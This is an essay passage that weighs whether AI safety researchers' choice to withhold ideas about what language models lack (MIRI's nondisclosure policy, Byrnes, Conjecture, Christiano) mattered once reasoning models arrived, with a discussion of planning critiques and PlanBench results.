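# Did silence about missing ingredients matter? The evidence from reasoning models

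## Why some researchers kept quiet about what language models lack, and what would test that choice

Some AI safety researchers believe that large language models lack something needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A few of them think they may know what the missing ability or algorithm is, and have chosen not to publish it because they fear someone would use it to build AGI before anyone knows how to make it safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, made non-disclosure its default in 2018. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, gave his own reasons for not publishing in a footnote to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023).

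Outsiders can rarely tell whether this sort of silence achieves anything, because they do not know what the researcher withheld or what would have happened otherwise. Reasoning models, which OpenAI and then other laboratories began to release in 2024, offer an unusual chance to find out, if the silent researchers had in mind the same gaps that critics had described openly for years. Those critics said that language models could not search (generate several possible steps, assess them and go back when one fails) or plan (find a sequence of actions that leads from a given state to a goal), and did not deliberate (spend more steps of thought on harder problems). Reasoning models do all three to some extent.

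### From base model to reasoning model

A language model starts out as a base model, which only predicts text. Developers split a very large body of writing into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the model's parameters to make each token more probable given the tokens before it. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the whole text. Training does not directly reward truth. If people usually get an exam question wrong in writing, a base model that also gets it wrong does well by this measure.

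A model that has to answer at once also uses roughly the same amount of computation for each token of its answer, however hard the question is. A chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before it answers, loosens that limit. Everything the model has written becomes input for the next token, so the text works like scratch paper, and a longer chain means more computation before the answer. Researchers call computation at this stage inference compute, to distinguish it from the computation used in training.

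Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, teaches the model to use the scratch paper well. The model writes many attempts at a problem. A checker compares each result with a known answer or runs the code against a set of tests, and training then makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. When the checker is automatic, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The checker is essential because it adds information from outside the model by sorting good attempts from bad. A commenter on the *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* (2026) pointed out that a model is already the best possible predictor of text sampled from itself, so training it further on enough of its own unfiltered output would not change it.

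A reasoning model is a language model that has gone through such training and now writes a long chain of thought before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these systems as generating and comparing multiple answers within that chain. It adds that their capabilities can change after development has finished, because an operator can allow them more computation per question. As an example, it cites 2025 results from Muennighoff and colleagues, whose model s1 did substantially better on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions when it had more computation. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article in Transformer by the same team, adds that developers now train all major general-purpose models this way, and that progress has been greatest on complex problems whose answers are easy to verify.

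Most reasoning models are still transformers, the neural network design behind nearly all language models, and they still produce one token at a time. Whether they count as a new ingredient or the old recipe with better training will matter below.

### The argument for silence

The case for keeping quiet runs as follows.

1. AGI needs an ingredient that language models lack.
2. I may know what it is.
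3. Publishing it would bring AGI sooner.
4. Sooner is worse, because safety work is not ready.
5. So I should not publish it.

Byrnes defends the opening premise at length in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and he offers the human brain as proof that one can exist. He describes the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm. The design of the whole brain has to fit into a fairly small genome, and it changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet it produced farming, science and rockets without modification. He states without argument his belief that language models lack this core and will not acquire it through RLVR or anything else. His standard for AGI is also stricter than usual. His example is an AI that founds a company and grows it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help.

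Many people accept that something is missing but have no secret solution to withhold. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (2025) lists memory, continuous learning, judgement and insight as candidates, then admits that its author does not know what the missing thing is. These candidates are functions, and telling a developer that models lack one of them, such as memory, provides a useful target. An algorithm that supplied the memory would be much more useful, so it is the natural thing to keep secret.

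The "may" in the argument is deliberate, because silence does not require confidence. Byrnes's footnote considers two cases. If his ideas are wrong, the world loses nothing by not hearing them; if they are right, spreading them could bring powerful AI marginally sooner. The first half of this is too quick, since a wrong idea in print can attract a correction, and its author may then spend the next five years on something better. Byrnes does allow that publication would have benefits, and judges that the costs mostly outweigh them. So the argument is a weighing, and one can write it roughly as an inequality. Silence pays when

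p × Δ × h > b

where p is the chance that the idea is right, Δ is the time by which publication would bring AGI forward if it is, h is the harm from each month of lost preparation, and b is the good that publication would do. Byrnes puts no numbers on any of these.

Most of the disagreement concerns Δ, and here a sceptic about language models has more reason to keep quiet than someone who expects scaling to suffice. If bigger models trained on more data will reach AGI anyway, the date depends mainly on chips, power stations and money, and a blog post about algorithms would barely change it. If scaling will not suffice, the date depends on when somebody has the right idea. Byrnes made this point in 2023, adding that algorithms matter to some extent even on the pure scaling view. In his later picture, ideas are even scarcer relative to everything else. He guesses that training the right kind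 of system from scratch would take about one consumer gaming GPU, and that perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research separate its first impressive results from superintelligence. On those assumptions, tens of thousands of actors could build it once they knew how, and not knowing how is nearly the only obstacle. Even saying that language models are a dead end carries a little of the same risk of bringing AGI sooner, since a laboratory that believed it would start spending its money elsewhere.

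Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) gives a reason to think Δ is small even if the sceptics are right about language models. He argues that frontier laboratories already have proposals for new paradigms lying around. They will not gamble on them while scaling still pays; if scaling stalls, they will try one after another, with the computing power already in place. Nor does he expect the wait to be long. He applies Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a thing which has lasted some number of years will probably last about as many again. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects the next advance of that size in about nine years, with a one-in-four chance of seeing it within three. (The figures follow if the chance of waiting longer than t years is 9/(9 + t).)

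If Alexander is right, publishing one more proposal would change little. But his argument assumes that the right proposal already exists, or that the laboratories would find it soon after they started looking. Byrnes rejects this assumption. Decades of work on the cortex have produced dozens of theories that contradict one another, and he thinks the people most likely to find the answer are researchers outside the big laboratories who work with toy models and publish openly. The value of silence depends heavily on which of them is right, and neither can show that he is.

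The b in the inequality also deserves more weight than a two-case argument gives it. Safety researchers who don't know what kind of system is coming may prepare for the wrong one. Byrnes concedes that keeping the workings of a new paradigm secret would also make public risk evaluations and widespread alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) impossible. Secrecy shields the opening premises from criticism too. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, a critic who found the case for a sudden leap uncompelling accepted that Byrnes might be unable to argue it properly for fear of giving something away, "in which case, fair enough". But readers then have no way to judge whether the secret is worth keeping.

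### Four questions

Reasoning models supply evidence from outside this closed circle. How much they supply depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Was the withheld ingredient the one that reasoning models supplied?
2. Did the gap close?
3. Did developers get there without the withheld idea?
4. Would publication have brought the result sooner?

Reasoning models are direct evidence about whether a researcher's silence mattered only if they use the ingredient the researcher kept quiet about. If that ingredient was reinforcement learning on chains of thought, others have since built it, and we can ask how they did so and whether the silence slowed them down. If it was the learning algorithm of the cortex, nobody has built it, and the arrival of reasoning models is equally compatible with the silence delaying it by years or not at all. At most, their arrival supports an argument by analogy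 that a field which filled one gap quickly may fill another quickly, and the analogy is weak if the gaps differ in kind.

The evidence suggests a mismatch in Byrnes's case. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, he singled out the cortex as the part that matters and said that developers already know about the brain's other useful components, such as temporal-difference learning (a standard form of reinforcement learning), and use them where they help. However, he wrote this in 2025, after the first reasoning models had appeared. People tend to remember their past views in ways that favor them, so a sealed, dated note would be better evidence of what anyone had in mind in 2023.

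A commenter on Byrnes's 2023 post distinguished three sceptical claims: that today's transformer language models will not become AGI just by being made larger, that no transformer trained on text prediction will, and that no transformer language model will at all. A sceptic who held only the first or second claim could recognise the missing ingredient in a reasoning model, but one who held the third must have had a different ingredient in mind.

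A model can score better on planning problems without having acquired whatever the sceptic meant by planning, so better scores don't prove that the gap has closed. Byrnes regards recent progress as a series of workarounds that took huge amounts of computation and engineering. If workarounds have closed a gap completely, a secret method for closing it has lost most of its value, except perhaps as a way to do it with less computation and engineering. If the gap is still open, the secret may still be worth keeping. But a sceptic's claim can be compatible with a great deal of progress. Byrnes said in 2026 that he would, if pressed, admit to surprise at how much language models can do, and that he should never have predicted a "plateau", since chess engines keep improving at chess without becoming good at anything else. He still expects permanent shortcomings on other axes. Such a view is coherent,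 but it can be refuted only if its holder names the axes.

If developers closed the gap with methods already in print, or worked out the withheld idea for themselves, silence did not prevent the result. If they needed the idea and obtained it only when someone leaked or published it, silence had been holding them back. Even when developers succeeded without help, secrecy may have delayed them. A laboratory that found a method unaided in 2024 might have found it in 2022 with help, and that two-year delay would be valuable to someone who thinks safety research is behind schedule.

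The last question is therefore about the counterfactual delay, meaning how much later a result came than it would have if the idea had been published. A long delay would show that step three of the argument was right about that idea. A delay near zero would mean that something other than the idea was holding developers up, such as computing power or the quality of their base models. No record can directly show the length of this delay.

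### Futile, unnecessary or unwise

Three criticisms of silence sound alike and need different evidence.

Silence was *futile* if the danger was real and keeping quiet did nothing to reduce it. In the inequality, this means the idea was right and Δ was zero. To establish this, one must show that the withheld ingredient matched the one that arrived, that the gap closed, that developers found the ingredient without help, and that there is good reason to think publication would not have sped them up.

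Silence was *unnecessary* if there was no danger to avert. The idea may have been wrong, or right but irrelevant to AGI, or the extra capability may have arrived without doing the harm the researcher feared. Silence can be unnecessary even if publication would have sped up progress considerably.

Whether silence was *unwise* depends on what the researcher could have known at the time. A driver who wears a seat belt and doesn't crash was not foolish to wear it, even though the belt turned out to be unnecessary. Likewise, a researcher in 2023 might have seen only a modest chance of being right about what language models lacked, but expected enormous harm from publishing the idea if it was right. To fault that researcher's silence, a critic has to show that these estimates were poor when they were made. Evidence could include that the supposed secret was already in widely read papers, that developers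 were plainly ignoring ideas of that kind, or that silence was doing large and visible harm to safety research.

Byrnes wrote in 2023 that asking AI researchers to stop publishing would not gain much time, "maybe a bit", and that he recommended it partly because he had no better plan. Evidence that the delay was short is therefore consistent with his view. To contradict him, evidence would have to show that there was no delay, or that even a short one did more harm than good.

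## 2018 to 2024: What safety researchers withheld

Safety researchers who withheld ideas between 2018 and 2024 differed in how much they revealed about them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) outlined its secret work, and Byrnes and some of his readers hinted at theirs. In other cases, outsiders know only that someone decided to keep quiet.

### MIRI's alternative to gradient descent

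In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, called this policy "nondisclosed-by-default" in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) and gave five reasons for it.

1. MIRI was in a hurry to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent.
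2. Half-formed ideas would be of little use to outsiders. He compared them to Michael Faraday's laboratory notebooks, which were far less useful than the equations James Clerk Maxwell later distilled from them.
3. Researchers would get further if they did not have to write up their work or defend their intuitions to a wide audience.
4. Insights into alignment might lead to insights into building more powerful AI, and researchers thought more freely when they did not have to worry about this.
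5. Even when the worry turned out to be silly, it was better to tell colleagues about an idea first and check its dangers before publication than to check before telling anyone.

The first three would also apply to harmless research. Soares reported that he and others at MIRI had caught themselves flinching away from ideas whose consequences they had not thought through, and that brainstorming went further at closed retreats. Much of the policy's purpose was therefore to help researchers work faster. The inequality p × Δ × h > b omits this benefit, which researchers could get even if publication would not have brought AGI forward at all.

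Soares used two comparisons to explain when alignment research might speed up AI. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, so that the user knows how large the rounding error could be. It does not make computers faster, and Soares thought MIRI should spread its results as widely as possible if they were like that. Probability theory worried him more. Knowing it is not enough to write a program that recognises cats, but the people who invented machine learning relied on it. Soares could not tell in advance which one MIRI's results would resemble, so he favoured caution and possibly very long delays. He added that the danger mattered less if deep learning was already very close to AGI, since MIRI's theories would then have no time to influence how anyone built it. Byrnes reasoned similarly five years later.

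Soares conceded that the policy would have serious drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get useful criticism, and show donors what they were paying for. Researchers elsewhere would miss insights that might have helped them, and some would waste time rediscovering the same things. He expected most of these problems to occur in full, but still thought the policy would let MIRI make faster progress overall. One reader of the announcement, who planned to write a dissertation on related problems, expected to work on questions MIRI had already answered.

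In the most ambitious strand of its secret work, MIRI looked for new foundations for optimisation (the search for solutions that score well on some measure) that people could understand and align from the start. Soares presented this as an alternative to gradient descent, which developers use to train nearly all modern neural networks. They measure the network's error, adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeat. MIRI also tried to work out parts of cognition in a form that people could inspect, and ran experiments on some alignment problems. The staff wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language closely tied to mathematical logic, and often thought about it in terms of type theory, the branch of logic behind Haskell's system for classifying data. Soares was not trying to beat existing machine learning on speed or efficiency, and he withheld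 the technical details.

In 2018 nobody involved expected this research to end soon. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes Soares as saying that it had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope left to make it their main effort. He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Progress had also been too slow, given how soon he thought AGI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work and others moved on to different experiments. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) says more mildly that the researchers had made less concrete progress than they expected and were looking for approaches more likely to succeed.

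MIRI's silence about this project probably did little to hold back reasoning models. Developers train those models entirely by gradient descent, first on text and then on rewarded chains of thought, and MIRI was trying to get away from that method. It is harder to say whether secrecy damaged the project itself. Outside critics might have spotted a flawed theory earlier and saved MIRI some of those years, or outside engineers might have fixed flawed execution. Donors continued to support MIRI, which by December 2020 had received $4.38 million that year from the foundation Open Philanthropy. But outsiders had to rely on MIRI's own statements that the work was promising in 2018 and that it had failed in 2020.

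### Hints from Byrnes and his readers

Byrnes published *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* on 27 April 2023, about six weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Mainly for theoretical reasons, he thought language models were unlikely to ever become AI that radically changes the world. He declined to argue the point, partly because of "infohazard issues", meaning the risk that information does harm if it spreads. In a footnote on the costs and benefits of explaining himself, he described what he was withholding only as "various idiosyncratic grand ideas" about what powerful AI needs and what language models lack.

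He believed that algorithms were the bottleneck, and that with better ones a system the size of GPT-4 or much smaller would be enough. He therefore asked AI researchers to keep relevant insights and tools off public repositories and out of conferences, and asked their managers to stop basing pay, hiring and promotion on open publications. He pointed out that private companies in most other industries publish far less, and gave SpaceX as an example. He made an exception for disclosures that help safety enough to outweigh the lost time. Other people worried about AI were then demanding a pause on giant training runs. He thought a pause would probably backfire if language models were a dead end, because effort would shift from scaling to algorithms.

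Byrnes was more forthcoming in the comments. Asked whether GPT-4 had surprised him, he said he had come to believe that reinforcement learning was necessary for dangerous levels of capability. He did not count reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers were using to make chatbots give answers that people rate highly. He said that was a finishing step, whereas reinforcement learning is central to how the brain works. He also said that researchers had known for decades how important flexible hierarchical planning is in people, but that nobody could get it to work really well in AI. Such planning involves breaking a goal into subgoals, and those into steps, and revising them along the way.

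More than a year before the first reasoning model came out, Byrnes had written in public comments that language models lacked reinforcement learning and good planning. He did not present either point as new. He said the conventional wisdom in machine learning was that reinforcement learning was "a janky mess", and that language models had succeeded largely by doing without it. He did not offer a way to make it work, and he called the lack of reinforcement learning just one of many deficiencies he had in mind, without listing the others. His footnotes suggest that he expected the eventual solution to lie outside deep neural networks, which is consistent with what he wrote in 2025 about the cortex but does not match reasoning models well.

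A reader in the same comments doubted that one or two insights would make much difference, since AI seemed to have advanced through many small improvements. If so, one person's silence about one idea cannot delay AI by much. Byrnes declined to discuss this because he considered the speed of AI progress off topic for his post. But the same reader had earlier asked how key insights could still be missing when so many researchers were working on algorithms, and Byrnes had replied that insights do not appear as soon as people look for them. His example was belief propagation, a method for calculating probabilities in a network of connected variables, which Judea Pearl published in 1982. Byrnes asked why nobody had published it in 1962 or 1922. One commenter answered that few people would have bothered with it before computers. Byrnes was unconvinced, because it would have run on a 1960s mainframe,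 and because Gauss had worked out the basic idea of the fast Fourier transform in 1805, though that calculation is just as tedious by hand.

Safety researchers have had much the same argument about Claude Shannon's theory of information. Some think nobody else was close to his main results, while others think somebody would have found them within a few years. The transistor is a clearer case, because several groups were already working toward it. History evidently includes both ideas that nobody else was close to and ideas that others would soon have found, and a researcher with an unpublished idea has to guess which kind it is.

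Two other commenters also withheld details. One agreed that language models would never reach AGI and, like Byrnes, preferred not to say much about why. This person did reveal that the answer was "not too different from what's being deployed right now", and feared that various people already knew most of what AGI requires. Another argued that the transformer design had greatly sped up training, in which a model absorbs existing information, but not inference, in which it generates new experience. The commenter thought this explained much of what GPT-4 lacked, and that further details were "probably not best discussed in public".

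The remark about inference is the most suggestive hint. A transformer can process a whole page of training text at once but has to generate text one token at a time, and reinforcement learning on chains of thought requires it to generate an enormous amount. Someone who wanted to make reasoning models cheaper to train could have started with inference. But the commenter may have been thinking of special hardware, a new architecture or something else.

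### Secrets with no visible content

Conjecture, a company that worked on alignment and trained and experimented on large models, had a more elaborate system. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) sorts every project into one of three levels. Only named individuals may know about a secret project, only members of certain groups about a private one, and anybody about a public one. Any new project that could conceivably advance AI capabilities starts out secret.

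Conjecture restricted information even among its own staff because the chance of a leak grows with the number of people who know a secret. If each of n people independently keeps every secret with probability q, the chance that nothing leaks is qⁿ. For 30 people, that chance is 74% if q is 99%, 21% if q is 95%, and 4% if q is 90%.

Conjecture's policy gives examples of presumed infohazards, including code, techniques and theories that make networks train faster. Conjecture also counted the news that it was using, or was interested in using, a published technique for this purpose, because such news would draw attention to the technique. When dozens of methods are in print, a laboratory can save a lot of time by learning which of them a competent team has chosen to pursue. Conjecture could therefore have withheld something useful about reinforcement learning or search without having invented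 anything, though nothing in the policy indicates that it did.

Tamsin Leake (2024) went further in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, arguing that nearly everything anyone might publish about AI is potentially dangerous. Leake reasoned that far more people and money go into making AI more powerful (capabilities research) than into making it safe, so an idea that helps both groups will usually help capabilities researchers more. Leake applied this even to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and to ideas already in print, since most people have not noticed most published ideas. Leake also argued that researchers who could not bear to keep their thoughts to themselves should stop thinking about AI. Leake accepted that this rule would make alignment harder, but thought that continuing to publish openly was worse.

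Leake's appeal is evidence of how seriously some people took the matter in May 2024. Because Leake asked for silence about the whole subject and had no particular discovery in mind, the appeal does not reveal what they were withholding. There is also no record of how many researchers complied.

### The case for sharing

Commenters on Leake's post objected that it is very hard to come up with an idea that helps capabilities much. They said high-level ideas are plentiful, but experienced researchers ignore most of them until someone produces strong evidence, so the valuable thing is knowing which ones are correct. They also argued that people cannot think well about aligning AI if they are afraid to think about AI.

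Others in the safety community argued that secrecy slows safety research more than capabilities research. Capabilities researchers were numerous, read one another's papers and could quickly test an idea by seeing whether a model improved, while safety researchers were few and had weaker ways of telling good ideas from bad. A secrecy rule that only safety researchers follow deprives them of one another's help without changing how capabilities researchers work. It also shuts out newcomers, who eventually make most of the discoveries in most sciences. Conjecture's own staff recognized the strength of this argument, estimating in a list of considerations behind the policy that 99% of ideas are "brain food" with no value unless people share them.

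In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, urged ARC Evals, a team that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, to publish more of its test tasks, results and observations. Some of these concerned language model agents, programs that have a model carry out a task in a series of steps, and might help other people build better agents. Christiano made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times the harms. He argued that developers who underestimate a model take too few precautions, and that governments tend to act only once they can see what AI can do. The people pushing hardest to build AI already know its strengths and weaknesses from using it daily, he argued, so publishing mainly informs everyone else.

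Christiano also questioned whether bringing progress forward is as costly as it looks. Suppose that someone speeds up AI by one day now by improving agents. Part of that improvement is work that others would have done later, so some of the day comes back; his guess was half. If a day of preparation near the end is worth v days now, the net effect is

0.5v − 1

which is positive once v exceeds 2. He put v at about 2 for technical safety work and often much more, because researchers will then be able to study the dangerous systems themselves. The inequality p × Δ × h > b treats every lost month as equally harmful, and Christiano's argument gives a reason not to. It is sensitive to his guess about the half day, though, and he had sympathy for estimates anywhere from 0 to 0.9. If only a fifth of the day comes back, v has to exceed 5. Even on his own figures he leaned only tentatively towards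 thinking faster progress on agents would be good, and he advised against pursuing it as a way of improving safety.

His remarks on chain of thought bear directly on reasoning models. By his account, people discovered the technique independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020, and OpenAI staff had discussed it before they trained the model. It didn't catch on at first because few people had access to GPT-3 and the technique did not yet work very well. A researcher who thought of it in 2020 and kept quiet would therefore have delayed it by weeks at most. But a curious user can discover chain of thought just by typing prompts, unlike a new learning algorithm.

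Christiano was defending the release of measurements and modest improvements to existing systems. He did not say that someone who had found the missing algorithm for AGI should publish it, so he and Byrnes disagree less than their conclusions suggest. When ARC Evals described some of its tests of GPT-4 and Claude the next day, it was still cautious enough to leave out the transcripts and the details of its agents.

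### Did anyone withhold the recipe for reasoning models?

No safety researcher is known to have withheld reinforcement learning on chains of thought, in these cases or any other.

ARC Evals may have come closest on deliberation, since its unpublished agent designs had a model work through a problem in steps. But these agents were arrangements of prompts and tools around an existing model, and Christiano's description of them mentions no new training method. Byrnes named reinforcement learning publicly, so whatever he kept back was more specific than that. The commenter who mentioned inference might have had something relevant in mind, but nobody can tell from one sentence.

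Some safety researchers had published the general idea years earlier. Christiano recalls in a footnote proposing in 2016 that models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback should solve harder problems by using chain of thought and breaking tasks into parts. He also recalls describing language model agents in a similar form in early 2015. In the discussion under his 2023 post, participants discussed using chain of thought to improve a model's answers and then using reinforcement learning to train the improvement back into the model. One critic expected developers to get further by applying reinforcement learning to language models in complicated environments, and thought the results would be hard to align. The participants disagreed about whether such training was safe, and any developer could read their discussion.

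### Why outsiders cannot audit silence

The lack of a documented case is weak evidence, because a well-kept secret leaves no documents. Conjecture told its staff to share secret information by word of mouth where possible, and to keep even the number of secret projects from anyone who did not need to know it. Employees who were asked directly could say that they were following a secrecy policy. Outsiders could therefore confirm that the policy existed, but not whether it had protected one important idea, twenty trivial ones or none. When an AI company hides its methods, by contrast, outsiders can still examine the product it sells.

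The known cases are also a biased sample, because they include too few in which silence worked. If a researcher keeps quiet about a good idea and nobody else finds it, the silence has worked, and the researcher still has good reason not to mention it. If somebody else publishes the idea, the researcher can safely speak up, but by then the silence looks futile. Researchers whose ideas turn out to be wrong may never tell anyone, and MIRI is unusual in having announced its failure.

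A researcher could make part of this checkable without revealing the idea. They would write it down, run the text through a cryptographic hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters that nobody can feasibly reverse, and publish the string. If they released the text years later, anyone could confirm that it produces the same string. This would prove what the researcher had thought of and by when, provided they had not published many strings and released only the text that turned out to be right. Conjecture's internal lists of who knew about each secret project would be a partial substitute if the company ever released them.

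Researchers who keep their ideas secret are also often badly placed to judge them. One participant in the debate over infohazards observed that a person can be bad at deciding what is dangerous for a very long time without noticing, because nothing corrects the mistake. Another, replying to Leake, thought that safety researchers outside the big laboratories tend to overrate how new their ideas are, since so much of the best work is unpublished or scattered across a literature they do not follow. Researchers usually correct such misjudgments by testing the idea or showing it to someone who knows the field. A researcher who is too worried to do either may keep the idea secret for years after a laboratory has tried it and found that it doesn't work.

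## 2019 to 2024: Search, planning and deliberation named in public as missing

Most of the people who said that language models could not search, plan or deliberate were not safety researchers, and they said it in prominent places. On 11 December 2019, more than three years before Byrnes brought up planning in the comments on his post, Yoshua Bengio gave a keynote on the subject at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Bengio was one of the pioneers of deep learning and turned to AI safety only later. In the keynote, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* (Bengio, 2019), he used a distinction that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made popular, between fast, intuitive, unconscious thought (System 1) and slow, deliberate thought, which includes reasoning and planning (System 2). Bengio put current deep learning under System 1 and future deep learning under System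 2, and asked whether bigger datasets and models and faster computers would be enough to reach System 2.

His list of what was missing included generalising to situations unlike the training data, understanding cause and effect, and better world models (internal models that predict how the world will change). He hoped to get these from networks of modules that can recombine in new ways, and from training that rewards quick adaptation. Little of this resembles the way developers later built reasoning models. But one idea in his slides fits those models well. He called for "efficient = trained search", apparently meaning that a neural network should learn where to look so it doesn't have to try everything.

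Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a similar diagnosis and proposed a whole new design. In the position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) wrote that a self-driving system may need thousands of trials to learn that taking a bend too fast ends badly, whereas people can predict this from intuitive physics. In slides from April 2022, he distinguished "Mode-1", in which a system reacts directly to what it perceives, from "Mode-2", in which it plans before it acts. Lokmat Times' *Most of today's AI will never lead to true human intelligence* (2022) quotes him as calling the popular approaches "necessary but not sufficient".

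By the end of 2023, some people regarded this as common knowledge. Willison (2023) posted remarks by Jeremy Howard, a machine learning researcher and teacher, who thought pretty much everybody agreed that current language models were not a path to superintelligence. Howard probably overstated the agreement, since many researchers still believed in scaling. He said that planning was clearly missing, and that models "just fail terribly" at simple stacking or graph-colouring problems, which require trying things and backtracking, unless their training included something similar. He also mentioned a theory that Q*, a rumoured OpenAI project, was trying to overcome this limit. Outsiders were therefore guessing in public that OpenAI was working on the gap about nine months before it released its first reasoning model, o1.

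### Why answering at once makes planning hard

The technical argument starts from the fact that a language model spends a fixed amount of computation on each token. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, observed that most machine learning systems perform a constant number of steps between input and output, while people can reason for as many steps as they need.

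Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, gave the example of asking a model a yes-or-no question about whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic. A program can eventually confirm any theorem that does follow, but it may run forever on one that does not, so no time limit is always long enough. The model takes no longer to answer a hard case than an easy one, so it cannot be using a method that is reliable in general.

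The fixed-computation argument is limited because a large network can learn during training to produce quickly the good answers that a long search would otherwise find, as Bengio explained on his blog. The rules of Go are few and simple, for instance, but a network needs to be very large and to train on a great many examples to play like a champion. The argument therefore implies that models will have trouble with hard problems unlike those in training, not that they will fail at every planning problem. This is close to what Howard described.

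LeCun had a further complaint, about commitment. In plain decoding, a model cannot delete a token once it has produced it. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard in March 2024, expressed the problem as

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

where e is the chance that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, and n is the number of tokens. If e is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time and an answer of 500 tokens less than 1% of the time. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

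His formula treats every token as equally risky and assumes that no later token can repair a mistake. The second assumption is reasonable for a final answer but wrong for scratch work, where a model that notices a mistake can say so and try another step. Before o1, even people working on the problem doubted that models would do this. Hunter Lightman, who spent years at OpenAI trying to improve models' mathematics, says in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* that he had not expected a next-token predictor to backtrack.

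A puzzle with three coloured blocks illustrates the difficulty. The yellow block is on the red block, and the blue block is on the table beside them. The goal is to have red on blue and blue on yellow. A hand can hold one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it.

A greedy solver takes whatever progress is available immediately. It cannot put red on blue yet, because red is covered, but it can pick up blue and stack it on yellow, which achieves half of the goal in two actions. Unfortunately red is now at the bottom of a pile of three, and the solver must undo its own work to reach it. The shortest solution begins with two actions that achieve neither half of the goal:

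1. Unstack yellow from red.
2. Put yellow on the table.
3. Pick up blue.
4. Stack blue on yellow.
5. Pick up red.
6. Stack red on blue.

A search program that tried the greedy opening could discard it and return to the starting position. A model writing out its final plan has already committed to those two actions. It can still recover by taking blue off again, which makes the plan ten actions long, but only if it tracks where the blocks are and detects the mistake. In a task with irreversible actions, one greedy move may ruin the plan.

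### How PlanBench tested planning

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) turned puzzles of this kind into a benchmark, *PlanBench*. Most of them worked at Arizona State University in automated planning, a field whose researchers had been writing programs to solve such problems for decades. Their main test, Blocksworld, has 600 problems with varying numbers of blocks. The prompt gives the model the rules in plain English, usually with one solved example, and the model must write a plan for a new arrangement. In other parts of PlanBench, the model has to find the optimal plan, predict the result of a series of actions, or revise a plan after something unexpected happens. Another domain, Logistics, involves delivering packages by truck and aeroplane.

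To mark an answer, software translates each line of the model's plan into a formal planning language and passes the result to VAL, a plan validator. A plan passes if every action is allowed when it occurs and the final state meets the goal. Any valid plan counts, even if it is longer than necessary. In one example, GPT-4 passed even though it moved a block for no reason and used six actions where four would have been enough.

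To test whether a model was planning or recalling familiar text about blocks, the researchers also wrote a version called Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the logic and changes the names. Picking up a block becomes "attack", putting it down becomes "succumb", and one object "craves" another instead of being on it. The changes make no difference to a conventional planning program. GPT-4 solved 34.3% of the ordinary problems and 4.3% of the disguised ones.

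To check whether the strange words had misled GPT-4, the researchers replaced the names with meaningless random strings of letters and digits, and its score fell to 2%. They concluded that its success on the ordinary version came more from matching patterns than from reasoning. GPT-4 also generally did no better on problems with short solutions than on those with long ones, although short solutions are normally easier to find by search.

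Kambhampati and colleagues repeated the test with newer models for the version of their paper they presented in 2024. Zero-shot prompts had no solved example, and one-shot prompts had one. The numbers are problems solved out of 600, except where marked.

| Model | Blocksworld, zero-shot | Blocksworld, one-shot | Mystery, zero-shot | Mystery, one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 289 | 0 | 8 |
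| GPT-4 Turbo | 241 | 138 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 213 | 170 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 210 | 206 | 1 | 26 |
| Llama 3 70B | 205 | 76 | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini Pro | 3 | 68 | 0 of 500 | 2 of 500 |

Claude 3 Opus solved 59% of the ordinary problems without an example, compared with GPT-4's 35%, so models were improving before anyone released a reasoning model. They were not improving on the disguised problems, where no model solved more than one without an example. Kambhampati and colleagues also reported that prompting a model to write out a chain of thought did little to improve its planning, so in their view the extra computation was not enough by itself. Later models did much better on these tests.

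However, the ordinary Blocksworld test doesn't require search. A solver can put every block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up, and VAL will accept the plan. A high score therefore would not prove that a model had learned to search. GPT-4's failures are evidence that it could not reliably apply a simple procedure or keep track of the blocks, as well as evidence that it could not look ahead. GPT-4 still failed many problems when Valmeekam and colleagues tried a more lenient check that allowed any action at any time.

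### Adding to language models or replacing them

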